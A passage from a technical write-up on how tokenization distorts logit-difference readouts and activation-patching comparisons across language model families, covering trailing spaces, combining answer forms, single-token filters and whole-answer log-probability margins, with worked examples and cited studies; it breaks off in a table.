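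Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. The supplied text stopped either at a word boundary inside a token or earlier, at the nearest token boundary. Qwen3-32B continued Chinese sentences correctly 94 per cent of the time from a token boundary, but only 15 per cent from inside a token. Across all the models and kinds of text tested, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer usually splits text.

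The effect on a logit difference may be much smaller than this, because the difference doesn't change if the forced boundary lowers the logits of both answers by the same amount. But if one answer would normally merge with the last letters of the prompt while the other starts a new token, the boundary penalizes only the first. The size of the penalty also depends on the model. In German, the log-probability of the correct next token fell by 3.65 for OLMo2 7B and by 6.61 for Qwen3-32B.

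A researcher can usually fix the prompt by hand. If the prompt ends in a space, the researcher should move the space to the start of the answer. If it ends partway through a longer token, they should move the characters belonging to that token into the answer. Token healing automates this by removing the prompt's last token and allowing only continuations that match the removed text, but removing one token isn't always enough. Token healing raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the German test from 16 to 83 per cent, while exact conversion to byte-level probabilities raised it to 100 per cent.

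Hayase and colleagues prove that a byte-pair encoding tokenizer could produce a token sequence whenever it could produce each neighbouring pair in it. The check therefore depends only on the tokens where prompt and answer meet. If every prompt in a dataset ends with the same token, a given answer should pass for all of them or for none. This doesn't hold for every type of tokenizer, and checking each prompt takes very little time anyway.

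English prompts may also become less safe. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained a tokenizer that first learns tokens within words and then merges across spaces, producing tokens such as " by the way" and " in the long run". An 8-billion-parameter model with this tokenizer scored 4.0 percentage points higher on average over 30 tasks than one with an ordinary tokenizer, and used 27 per cent less compute to run, so developers have good reason to adopt the idea. A prompt ending in "by the" can then stop partway through the token " by the way". Many of the new tokens join a preposition to "the" or "a", so answers that start with an article are probably more at risk than answers that are names.

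### "Mind the Gap": the space before an answer letter

Multiple-choice tests of language models often end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. Some published evaluations put a space after the colon and score "A", while others omit the space and score " A". *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the effect of this choice. It tested 15 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-Neo families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU knowledge benchmark.

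All 15 models were more accurate when the space was part of the answer token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. The gains ranged from 0.11 percentage points for Mistral 7B to 2.46 for Llama 3.1 8B. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell for 12 models, significantly for 10 of them, and rose slightly or moderately for the other three. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for five of the models.

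| Model | Accuracy, letter alone | Accuracy, space and letter | Calibration error, letter alone | Calibration error, space and letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |

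The choice also changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led when the study scored the letter alone, and Qwen 2.5 72B led when it scored the space and letter together. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, the same choice changed Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy by 11.7 points.

A reasonable argument for scoring the letter alone is that the list of options in the prompt contains "A" without a space, so the model could answer by copying a token it has just read. *Mind the Gap* tested this by adding a space before each letter in the list. For Llama 3.1 8B, joining the space to the answer letter still helped, but by 1.36 points instead of 2.46. The usual tokenization of "Answer: A" seems to matter more than an exact match with the list. When the study labelled the options with digits, both conventions gave identical results, because the tokenizer separates the space from a digit in either case.

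A prompt that ends in "Answer: " fails the joint-encoding check, but the loss of accuracy here is far smaller than the losses Xu and colleagues found. A likely reason is that the test compares only four letters, all affected by the same misplaced space, so most of the distortion cancels. The remaining distortion varies between models, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. *Mind the Gap* measured accuracy and calibration, not patching effects, so it doesn't show how much a trailing space would change a recovery fraction.

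Punctuation can cause similar trouble. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models that answer questions about images, using 48 ways of formatting the options. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" never appears in the prompt. Models with such tokenizers were often less accurate in those formats. Gemma 3, whose tokenizer always kept the letter separate, had the most stable accuracy, although with only seven models this could have other causes.

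### Combining the forms of an answer

Even with a clean prompt, a model may write " True", "True" or " TRUE", and a readout that includes only one of these can miss the model's answer. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) reports an extreme case from POPE, a benchmark that tests vision-language models with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. One readout compared a single token for yes with a single token for no, but the model's actual answer began with some other token on all 9,000 questions. On the benchmark's hardest split, the readout recorded "yes" for 76 per cent of the questions, although "yes" is correct for only half.

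A more robust readout includes several forms of each answer and combines their scores. There are three common ways to do this.

- The best form uses the highest logit among the forms of each answer. *RAMP* (2026) does this for yes/no questions, with every form of "yes" and "no" that is a single token.
- The mean of logits averages the logits of all forms of an answer.
- The summed probability adds the probabilities of all forms and takes the logarithm of the total. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) adds probabilities in this way over four forms of each word, in lower case or with an initial capital and with or without a space.

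In each case the readout is the score for answer a minus the score for answer b. For the summed probability, the normalizer Z cancels as it does in an ordinary logit difference, so logits are enough to compute it:

readout = log Σ exp(z(t)) over the forms of a − log Σ exp(z(t)) over the forms of b

The three methods can disagree about which answer the model prefers. Suppose the logits are 5 for " True", −3 for "True", 4 for " False" and 3 for "False".

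| Method | Score for True | Score for False | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best form | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Mean of logits | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Summed probability (before subtracting log Z) | 5.00 | 4.31 | +0.69 |

A model with these logits is about twice as likely to write a form of True as a form of False, as the summed probability indicates. The mean gives the opposite answer because it counts "True" without a space, which the model almost never writes, as much as " True". The same weighting can distort a patching result. If a patch raised the logit of "True" from −3 to 2, the mean readout would rise from −2.5 to 0, but the summed-probability readout would rise by only 0.05 because "True" without a space would still be rare.

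An answer's best form and the summed probability of its forms usually give similar scores. Summing over n forms can raise the score above that of the best form by at most log n, which is 0.69 for two forms and 1.61 for five. The gap is largest when several forms are equally likely. The best form suits questions about what a model will write when it always picks the most likely token. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* proves that comparing the best forms then gives the same verdict as reading the first generated token, provided there are no ties and that token is in one of the two sets. The summed probability is better for questions about how likely each answer is.

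*Lexical Redefinition* counts each token only once when summing, because two forms may begin with the same token. If the tokenizer splits a form, it uses the form's first token, which brings back the bias from other words with the same beginning. Some forms that look like variants of the answer are different words, such as "Turkey" and "turkey", and a token without a leading space may be a fragment of a longer word. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) examined 100 pairs of tokens that differed only in the leading space and found that 53 had very similar meanings. About half of the other pairs clearly differed, such as " he" as a word and "he" inside "breathe". A researcher should therefore include a form only if it would be a correct answer at that point in the prompt.

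### Why "Every Ablation Is a Dose" averages logits

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compare Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models to study why other parts of a model seem to compensate when a researcher removes one component. The models judge whether a statement is true or false, and the prompt ends in "Answer:" with no trailing space. The readout averages the logits of up to five forms each of "true" and "false", leaving out any form that isn't a single token in the model's vocabulary.

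Ahmad and colleagues average the logits so that the scale stays comparable when the two answers keep different numbers of forms. This is a good reason not to sum the logits. If one answer had one more form than the other, adding 5 to every logit would change the difference between the two sums by 5 but leave every probability the same. Averaging the logits avoids this problem, but so does summing the probabilities.

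The average still depends on which forms are left, and these can differ between tokenizers. This is a serious weakness for comparisons across model families. If another model's tokenizer had no single token for "True" without a space, the calculation above would leave out that form's logit of −3. The mean readout would rise from −2.5 to +1.5, while the summed probability would change by less than 0.001.

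Ahmad and colleagues also prefer raw logits because their interventions are linear changes to the residual stream, and normalizing would make the measured effect depend on the rest of the vocabulary. Normalizing does have this effect on the probability of a single answer, but the normalizer cancels in the summed-probability readout. Their point about linearity is stronger, because the contributions of different components roughly add up with a mean of logits, as they do with an ordinary logit difference. The summed probability gives more weight to more likely forms, and an intervention changes those weights.

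This matters for their main finding, that a component's effect on the readout changes almost linearly with the strength of an intervention elsewhere in the model. A nonlinear readout would make that relationship harder to detect. The mean is therefore a sensible choice for testing the relationship within one model, but it is less suitable for comparing effect sizes between models. The total effect on the readout was 7.78 in Llama and 18.76 in Qwen, and some of that gap could come from the forms each tokenizer kept or from the overall scale of the logits. The share of the effect due to the most important neurons, 53 to 57 per cent in all four models, is a safer comparison because differences in scale cancel out.

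The readout also determines which data the study uses. Ahmad and colleagues keep a pair of statements only if the mean favours the right verdict on both. With the logits in the example, they would discard a true statement that the model was twice as likely to call true as false. Repeating the selection and the main measurements with summed probabilities would show whether this affects their results.

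### How "Do Llamas Work in English?" chose its answer tokens

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had to deal with several of these problems at once in an influential earlier study, *Do Llamas Work in English?*, which investigated whether Llama 2 models use English internally when they read and write other languages. They gave the models tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese and applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. They then compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent, "flower". The English word was more likely in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer.

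For the main experiments, Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, which left 139 words. Other languages had far fewer single-token words, with only 45 of the 104 German words in the study, 31 of the 56 French and 15 of the 115 Russian. They therefore added up the probabilities of every token that could begin a word, with or without a leading space. For "flower" these included "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower". For Chinese and Russian they also included the tokens for single bytes, which Llama 2 uses to spell characters missing from its vocabulary. To tell each language apart from English, they discarded any word that shared a first token with its English translation, such as the French "photographier", which can begin with "photo" just as "photograph" does.

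This rule prevents the French and English answers from counting the same token, but it doesn't exclude tokens that could begin other words. The token "f" can begin many English words besides "flower", and about 4,000 Chinese characters can share the same first byte. This may do little harm at the final layer, since a trained model rarely spells a common word in an unusual way. But the logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to layers that the model never uses to write tokens directly, so short pieces could receive probability there for other reasons. Extra probability on a shared Chinese byte would make Chinese look stronger, so it can't explain why English came first, but extra probability on "f" or "fl" could contribute to that result. Repeating the Chinese experiment with only the whole-word tokens for each answer would show how much the short pieces matter.

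## Restricting the test to answers that are one token in every model

The most common way to handle answers that split into several tokens is to leave them out. The researcher encodes each candidate answer with every model's tokenizer, using the spacing and capitals that the prompt requires, and keeps only the items whose answers are one token in every model. This leaves fewer items, but the first-token logit difference then compares whole words, except where an answer's token can also begin a longer word, as " Mark" can begin "Markus".

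### Per-model filters and intersections

A per-model filter checks the items against each model's own tokenizer, so each model gets its own list. An intersection keeps an item only if it passes under every tokenizer, so all models are tested on the same items. In the running example, tokenizer A encodes all four names as single tokens, and tokenizer B does so only for Peter. A per-model filter would give model A six pairs of names and model B none. The intersection would contain only Peter, so it would have no pairs to compare.

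The per-model filter discards less, but differences between two models' results may then come from the items. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) has a version of this problem in its comparison of three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. The paper argues that Qwen2.5 concentrates each behaviour in very few attention heads because groups of its heads share some of their weights, while every head in Pythia has its own. For indirect object identification, Venkatesh sampled 500 sentences for each model and kept those in which both names were single tokens. Switching off one head removed at least 80 per cent of the logit difference in every Qwen2.5 model, while the same reduction in the Pythia models required switching off two to five heads.

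A second task used 493 facts with single-token answers. Venkatesh tested each model both on the facts it answered correctly and on the facts that all three models in its family answered correctly. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to switch off to reduce accuracy by 80 per cent.

| Model | Facts the model knew | Heads needed | Facts its family shared | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
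| Pythia-160M | 91 | 135 | 84 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 36 | 84 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 4 | 84 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 1 | 230 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 1 | 230 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 1 | 230 | 1 |

For Pythia-6.9B, the choice of facts changed the result from 4 heads to 93, although every answer was supposed to be a single token. The shared facts are easier, since even the smallest Pythia model answered them correctly. They are also shared only within a family, so the comparison of 93 heads with one head is between a result on 84 facts and a result on 230. The prompt formats also differed between the two families. At most 84 facts could have been shared across all six models.

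The direction of the finding seems more reliable than its size, because the larger Qwen2.5 models needed one head on either list. For the 0.5B model, the paper's text also gives a figure of eight. The difference was in the same direction on a third task, which asked models to continue random repeated tokens and so involved no words that a tokenizer could split. The Qwen2.5 models needed two to six heads on this task, and the two Pythia models that could do it needed 22 and 28. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, so the cause is not established.

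### How the MIB benchmark treats names and numbers

For *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used only names that are one token in all of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-2. They checked each name after "I am", which tests the form with a leading space that their indirect-object sentences also need.

Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 encode the answers to the benchmark's sums as single tokens, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 use one token per digit. Mueller and colleagues therefore left Gemma and Qwen out of arithmetic when they compared methods for finding circuits. GPT-2 answered almost none of the sums correctly, so the published arithmetic results for that comparison cover only Llama. Another part of the benchmark looks for where a model stores a single concept, such as a carried digit. Gemma could be included there because the score checks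 the complete output.

Restricting the sums to one-digit answers would have kept all the tokenizers in the test, but it would have changed what the test measured. Only 55 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 have a one-digit sum, and none of those requires carrying. Dropping the models was the better decision, though it meant losing the comparison between families.

### Matching the task as well as the readout

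The best argument for the filter is that keeping the two-digit sums and scoring every token of the answer would still compare models on different tasks. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) points out that a model trained to predict the next token has to work out exactly one token in each forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces a prediction. Given 347 + 231, a model that writes whole numbers as single tokens must compute all three digits of 578 at once, while a model that writes one digit per token only has to produce the 5 and can compute the 7 later, with the 5 already in its input.

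A patch at the last prompt position therefore acts on the whole calculation in one model and perhaps only on its first step in the other. No scoring rule can remove that difference. Baeumel and colleagues don't discuss single-token filters, but their argument supports using them, because if an answer is one token in every model, every model has to determine it in one forward pass.

To show that the output side matters, they trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition and varied the tokenization of the question and the answer separately. One model read and wrote digits, one read and wrote whole numbers, and two read one format and wrote the other. They wrote the numbers backwards, units first, so that each digit could be computed without the ones after it. Across ten random starts, the models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, whichever way they read the question,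 while those that wrote whole numbers learned less reliably.

The team looked more closely at the most accurate versions, which fit this pattern less neatly. The model that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9 per cent, about the same as the 98.6 per cent for the model that read whole numbers and wrote digits. The model that used whole numbers for both reached 85.3 per cent. Reading digits apparently helps a model that has to write whole numbers, so the input format matters too.

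The models' internal activations support the argument more clearly. Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each digit of the result from the activations at the equals sign. In models that wrote digits, the classifiers could read the units digit but did little better than chance on the other two. In models that wrote whole numbers, information about all three digits was available by the last layer. An experimenter who patched the activations at the equals sign would find most of the answer in the models that wrote whole numbers, but only a third of it in those that wrote digits.

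Ordinary text puts the most significant digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry from the digits after it. When the team repeated the experiment in this order, the digit-writing models represented some of the later digits. The classifiers' accuracy on the second digit rose from 11 to 29 per cent in one model and from 12 to 69 per cent in the other. The contrast between real model families may therefore be weaker than in the first experiment.

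Researchers rarely account for this. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested tokenized numbers, and 83 compared models that write numbers one digit at a time with models that write them in larger chunks, without noting the difference. Most of the others tested only one kind of model. The survey doesn't show how many conclusions would change if tokenization were considered, and the effect may be small where a model writes out its intermediate steps before answering.

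Restricting the test to one-token answers doesn't remove the effects of different training, either. A model trained to write whole numbers as single tokens learns different methods from one trained to write digit by digit, and it uses them for one-digit answers too. In earlier work that the paper cites, Baeumel's group found separate pathways for each digit position in large models with multi-digit tokens, but only one pathway in models that write single digits. The filter equalizes the models' task in the experiment, which is probably as much as a choice of test items can achieve.

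### How fast the shared set shrinks

The set of answers that are one token in every model can shrink but not grow as a study adds models, and how much it shrinks depends mainly on how different their vocabularies are. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) fed each model the same token twice and compared the predictions that followed, which required strings that were one token in every model. The study began with 4,090 candidates, mostly frequent words from an English-heavy training corpus, with and without a leading space. Twelve models trained on that corpus shared 3,471 of them as single tokens. A wider group of nineteen models, with seven kinds of tokenizer, still shared 3,355.

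Adding one model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens for a non-Latin script cut the shared set from 3,471 strings to 152. The set therefore stays large among models built mainly for English, at least for frequent words, but can shrink sharply when a study includes a model built for another language.

Vera Zúñiga mentions using pairwise intersections, which compare each pair of models on the strings those two share. One unusual model then no longer shrinks the set for all the others. But the comparison of Llama with Qwen would use a different set of strings from the comparison of Llama with Gemma, so a researcher couldn't rank all the models on one scale. A fair compromise would be to rank the models on the common set and report results on the larger pairwise sets as a check.

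### Which names survive the filter

The remaining items are not a random sample of the originals. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tested 497,583 first names, taken mainly from Florida's voter register, with the tokenizers of 12 models. Of these names, 23,095 were a single token in at least one model, but only 4,052 (0.8 per cent of all the names tested) were a single token in all 12. The number of single-token names ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek's tokenizer to 20,020 for that of Aya, a multilingual model family.

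Common names are more often a single token, but the share varies by gender and race. Among 7,469 frequent names with a clear demographic association, 50 per cent of the names borne mostly by men were a single token in at least one model, compared with 26 per cent of those borne mostly by women. The share was 47 per cent for names associated with white Americans and 18 per cent for names associated with Black Americans. It was lowest for the names of Black women, at 12 per cent, and highest for those of white men, at 65 per cent.

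Frequency and length don't explain all of this. After adjusting for both, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the odds of being a single token were 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for white-associated ones. Part of the remaining gap could arise because a name's frequency in the Florida register may differ from its frequency in the text that tokenizers learn from. Whatever the cause, an indirect-object dataset built from single-token names will overrepresent white men, and researchers studying how models treat different people should check its composition before relying on it.

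### What a finding on frequent words says about rare ones

Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether models process single-token names differently. They formed 200 pairs, each with one name that was a single token in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 3B and one that took two or three tokens in all three. The names in a pair were similar in frequency, length and demographic association. They gave each model a short description of a fellowship applicant, job applicant, patient or borrower and had it complete "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". They used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and one middle layer per model. On the other half, they measured how strongly that layer favoured words such as "competent" or "reliable".

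On average, the single-token name was more strongly linked to the relevant concept in all four settings, and the probability of the related adjectives was 2 to 3 percentage points higher. Most of the effect came from Qwen. On the study's weighted score, Qwen's gaps ranged from 0.154 to 0.366 and Llama's from 0.002 to 0.026, while Ministral's gap was negative for borrowers. At the output, the average gap reversed for job applicants and patients.

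The study can't establish that tokenization caused these gaps, because a single-token name has probably appeared more often in training than its partner, even when the two are closely matched in the voter register. But the filter selects for both tokenization and training frequency, so it affects results through both. Patching effects measured on single-token names may therefore be larger or smaller than those for other names, by an amount that depends on the model.

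The location of a mechanism may generalize better than its strength. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and patched in activations from prompts with a different number or with the two animals swapped. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, the patched answer depended on whether the condition was true in the other prompt. From layer 23 on, it depended on which word the other prompt called for. They repeated the experiment with two-token answers, such as "wheelbarrow" and "snow leopard", and scored the complete answers. At the chosen middle layer, changing the condition flipped 99 per cent of the answers, while swapping the words flipped 2 per cent. The boundary between the two patterns stayed at layer 23.

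The stage that selects the word was much more specific. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a direction in activation space that switched a model between "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly. Applied to "fox" and "owl", the same direction worked in at most 1.3 per cent of cases in each of the three models tested. All four words are common single tokens, so a result from even a perfectly filtered dataset may apply only to the two tokens tested. A finding about how a model evaluates the question is more likely to apply to rare answers than a finding about how it writes the answer, although the evidence from split answers comes from one model and an artificial task.

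If one model's tokenizer splits some of the answers, researchers can use their own data from that model to test whether a result extends to the items that the filter removed. With a readout that scores complete answers, they can compare the most important components for single-token answers with those for split answers. Agreement would justify extending the result to those items.

### Letters as answers

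Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these losses. The options can be rare names or long phrases if the model answers with A, B, C or D. Each letter is a single token in almost every vocabulary, as long as the researcher handles the space before it correctly.

Multiple-choice questions change the task, because the model only has to recognize the right answer and find its letter instead of producing the answer itself. Mueller and colleagues found good evidence that Llama and Gemma first work out the position of the right option and then retrieve its letter. A patching experiment on such questions may therefore identify components that track positions in a list, which play no part when the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in".

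Unfamiliar labels also reduce accuracy more in some models than in others. On simple questions about the colour of an object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B always chose the right letter from A to D, but its accuracy fell to 52 per cent when Mueller and colleagues used random letters such as E, Z, F and L. Gemma 2 2B fell from 100 to 70 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B only from 92 to 90. Replacing the letters with the digits 1 to 4 barely reduced accuracy. A comparison based on labels should therefore use familiar ones, and repeating it with digits is an easy check.

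### When the first token is not the model's answer

A comparison of four letters always ranks one highest, even if the model was about to write something else. *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the most likely option letter at the first token with the answer that chat models went on to write. The two disagreed in more than 60 per cent of cases in the worst settings. A chat model may begin with "My" or "Sure", or refuse to answer, and the ranking of the letters at the first token need not match its eventual choice.

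The models in that study are now old, and the results from MIB suggest that the problem depends heavily on the task. Mueller and colleagues measured how often a model's first choice was right and how often it ranked the right answer above the other options. The table gives both figures as percentages for the name task and the four-option colour questions.

| Model | Names: own first choice | Names: best of the options | Letters: own first choice | Letters: best of the options |
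|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small | 92 | 100 | 6 | 30 |

For the three newer models, the letter questions show no gap. The prompts end in "Answer:", which leaves little to write except a letter. GPT-2 rarely answered correctly when its output was unrestricted, but the restricted comparison gave it a score slightly above chance. On the name task, Llama always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but for 29 per cent of the prompts its most likely next token was neither name. The logit difference is still valid for those prompts, but it compares two names that Llama often wouldn't have written.

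### Requiring a minimum probability on the labels

Patching makes this worse, because a patch can damage the model so badly that neither label remains a likely answer. If the probability of "cat" falls to 0.002 and that of "dog" to 0.001, the logit difference is still 0.69 in favour of "cat". If "dog" was more likely before the patch, the experiment would count this as a successful flip.

To guard against this, Thavarasa and Sukumar count a patch as flipping the answer only if the two labels together have a probability of at least 0.30 after the patch. As a control, they replaced the activation with a random vector of the same length, which carries no information about the rule. With the 0.30 minimum, this flipped only about 2 per cent of the answers.

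The team chose the 0.30 threshold by judgement, but fixing it in advance prevented them from tuning it to the result. Other researchers should check whether a stricter or looser value changes their conclusions. The total should include every valid form of each label, such as "Dog" and "dog". Reporting how many patches fall below the minimum would also help, because Thavarasa and Sukumar count these as failures to flip, which groups patches that broke the model with patches that did nothing.

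A study may instead discard such items, but the minimum then becomes another per-model filter, and the models again end up with different questions unless the researcher removes an item from all of them whenever it fails in one. The minimum is also too easy to pass when answers are split. In their test with two-token answers, Thavarasa and Sukumar added up the probabilities of the first tokens only, and a first token such as " snow" can reach 0.30 even when the model would not continue with " leopard".

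## Scoring the whole answer

When a tokenizer splits an answer into several tokens, a researcher can score all of them instead of only the first. The readout then measures the probability of the whole answer rather than of a fragment that other words may share. This method works for names, numbers and phrases of any length, so a study can keep items that a single-token filter would remove.

### The whole-answer log-probability and margin

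The whole-answer log-probability of an answer a is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the answer tokens before it:

S(a) = log P(a₁ | prompt) + log P(a₂ | prompt, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | prompt, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The whole-answer margin between answers a and b is S(a) − S(b).

The researcher can score an answer without having the model generate it, by appending the answer's tokens to the prompt and running the model once on the whole sequence. This technique is called teacher forcing. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so one run gives all the terms. The logits at the last prompt position give the probability of a₁, the logits at the position of a₁ give the probability of a₂, and so on. It is easy to mistakenly look up a token's score at its own position, where the model is already predicting the token after it.

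The researcher also has to convert the logits to log-probabilities at each position before adding them, because logits from different positions have no common zero point. Two multi-token answers need separate runs because their sequences differ after the prompt, while two single-token answers can share one run.

The table applies this to the running example.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
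| Martin | ln 0.20 = −1.61 | ln 0.45 + ln(0.20/0.45) = −0.80 − 0.81 = −1.61 |
| Peter | ln 0.30 = −1.20 | ln 0.30 = −1.20 |
| Margin | −0.41 | −0.41 |

The first-token logit difference for model B was +0.41, so the margin corrects both the size and the sign. The margin is also +0.29 for Martin against Maria in both models, whereas model B's first-token readout was zero for every prompt. The patch that seemed to recover 45 per cent of the difference in model A and 34 per cent in model B recovers 45 per cent in both when measured by the margin. The patch that only promoted Maria recovers nothing in either model.

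### A patching study that scores complete numbers

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses this margin in activation patching. It tests whether two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, can give the exact value of one bar in a synthetic bar chart. Each test pairs an original chart with a counterfactual one that differs in a single feature, such as the bar's height or the axis scale, and therefore has a different right answer. The original chart is the clean run and the counterfactual is the corrupted run. The patching result is a recovery fraction, computed from the whole-answer margin between the two right answers.

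The bar-height test shows why the score should cover the whole number. The study changed the height by one tick of the vertical axis, which was worth either 5 or 10. A change from 41 to 51 alters the first digit, but a change from 41 to 46 doesn't. Qwen 2.5 models write numbers one digit at a time, so the first-token logit difference between 41 and 46 would be zero in every run. About half of the pairs on charts with ticks of 5 would be useless for this reason, and the remaining pairs would all cross a multiple of ten.

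Patching the part of the image around the changed top of the bar recovered 78 per cent of the margin in Qwen and 94 per cent in InternVL. Patching the unchanged lower part recovered 33 and 49 per cent. The top mattered more than the lower part for about 95 per cent of the 500 pairs in each model, which is good evidence that both models rely mainly on the top of the bar for the value.

The gap between 78 and 94 per cent is weaker evidence about the models, because Qwen received larger images and divided them into a finer grid, so the same region of the chart corresponds to different sets of image tokens. When the study enlarged Qwen's patched region to include neighbouring tokens, recovery rose to 91 per cent. Scoring the whole number rules out one source of error in this comparison, but the result evidently also depends heavily on how well the patched regions match.

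Whole-answer scores can also compare more than two answers. In another test, the study took the bar's height from one chart and the axis scale from a second, patched both into a third, and scored four candidate values. The value implied by the new combination ranked first in 99.6 per cent of cases for InternVL and 90.8 per cent for Qwen. Both models had read all the charts correctly without a patch, so the results apply only to successful readings.

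### What a patch at the last prompt position can reach

Scoring the whole answer makes the unpatched readouts agree, but the same patch can still have different effects in the two models. Model A predicts all of Martin at the last prompt position, while model B predicts only " Mar" there. Model B predicts "tin" at the next position, where the residual stream starts from the embedding of " Mar". A patch at the last prompt position can influence the prediction of "tin" only through attention heads in later layers, so a patch made after the last attention layer can't influence it at all.

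In an extreme case, the experimenter takes the corrupted run and replaces the whole residual stream at the last prompt position, after the last layer, with its clean value. In model A the output becomes identical to the clean output, so the recovery is 100 per cent. In model B the patch restores the first-piece term from −0.41 to +0.41, but the log-probability of "tin" stays at its corrupted value of −1.79, so the margin is −1.39 and the recovery is only 45 per cent. (The earlier patch had the same recovery by coincidence.) The two recoveries differ by more than a factor of two, even though the readout is correct in both models.

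The likely symptom in real data is a layer profile that falls too early. If an experimenter patches the last prompt position layer by layer, a model with split answers will lose recovery in the last layers, because fewer attention heads remain to carry the patch to later positions. The model could then appear to store the answer elsewhere by those layers. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* patches the final prompt token, among other locations, and finds that recovery there becomes more prominent in later layers. This late-layer recovery may be an underestimate, because in a model that writes single digits, patching that token in the last layer couldn't change the margin between values that share a first digit, such as 41 and 46.

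One remedy is to patch every position that predicts a token of the answer. With teacher forcing, the clean and corrupted runs both contain " Mar" after the prompt, so the experimenter can patch that position too. The last-layer patch then recovers 100 per cent in both models. The intervention in model B now covers two positions instead of one, but this is probably the fairer match because, as Baeumel and colleagues argued, a model that splits an answer can compute part of it at the later positions.

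This problem is smaller for patches at earlier positions, such as the subject of the sentence or the image. All answer tokens can attend to those positions, so a patch there can reach each token by a similar route. Late layers remain a concern at any position before the answer, because attention has to carry the information forward in every model.

### Why the normalizers no longer cancel

In the whole-answer margin, the normalizer cancels only for the first piece. If model B also split Peter into " Pet" and "er", the margin would be

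[z(" Mar") − z(" Pet")] + [z′("tin") − log Z′] − [z″("er") − log Z″]

where one dash marks logits after " Mar" and two dashes mark logits after " Pet". The model reads different text in the two cases, so Z′ and Z″ are different sums, and neither drops out. If only one answer splits, a single uncancelled normalizer remains.

Each normalizer depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary. A component that raises the logit of "ia" after " Mar" lowers the probability of "tin" without changing the logit of "tin". This is the right result, because Maria has become more likely and Martin less likely, but the component's effect is no longer the projection of its output onto a fixed direction. The separate effects of two components on log Z also don't sum to their joint effect, so a researcher can't divide the margin into one direct contribution per component.

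Patching doesn't need this additivity, since it measures each effect by rerunning the model. Gradient methods such as EAP-IG still work in principle, because the margin is a smooth function of the activations. But they now have to approximate a more curved function, so it would be sensible to check their highest-ranked components by patching.

When two answers begin with the same pieces, a linear readout is available at the first position where they differ. Martin and Maria share " Mar" in model B, so their first-piece terms are equal and cancel. At the next position, the model scores "tin" and "ia" after the same text. Their logit difference there is ln(0.20/0.15) = +0.29. This is the complete margin, and the usual methods for attributing a logit difference apply to it. Any further pieces would again bring in separate normalizers.

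### Reporting the first piece and the remainder separately

A single recovery fraction doesn't show whether a patch changed the first piece of an answer or the rest. Researchers can report the two parts side by side without another run, because the run that gives the whole-answer score already contains both. The table shows both parts for Martin against Peter in model B, using the patches from the earlier examples.

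| Run | First-piece term | Remainder | Whole-answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.41 | −0.81 | −0.41 |
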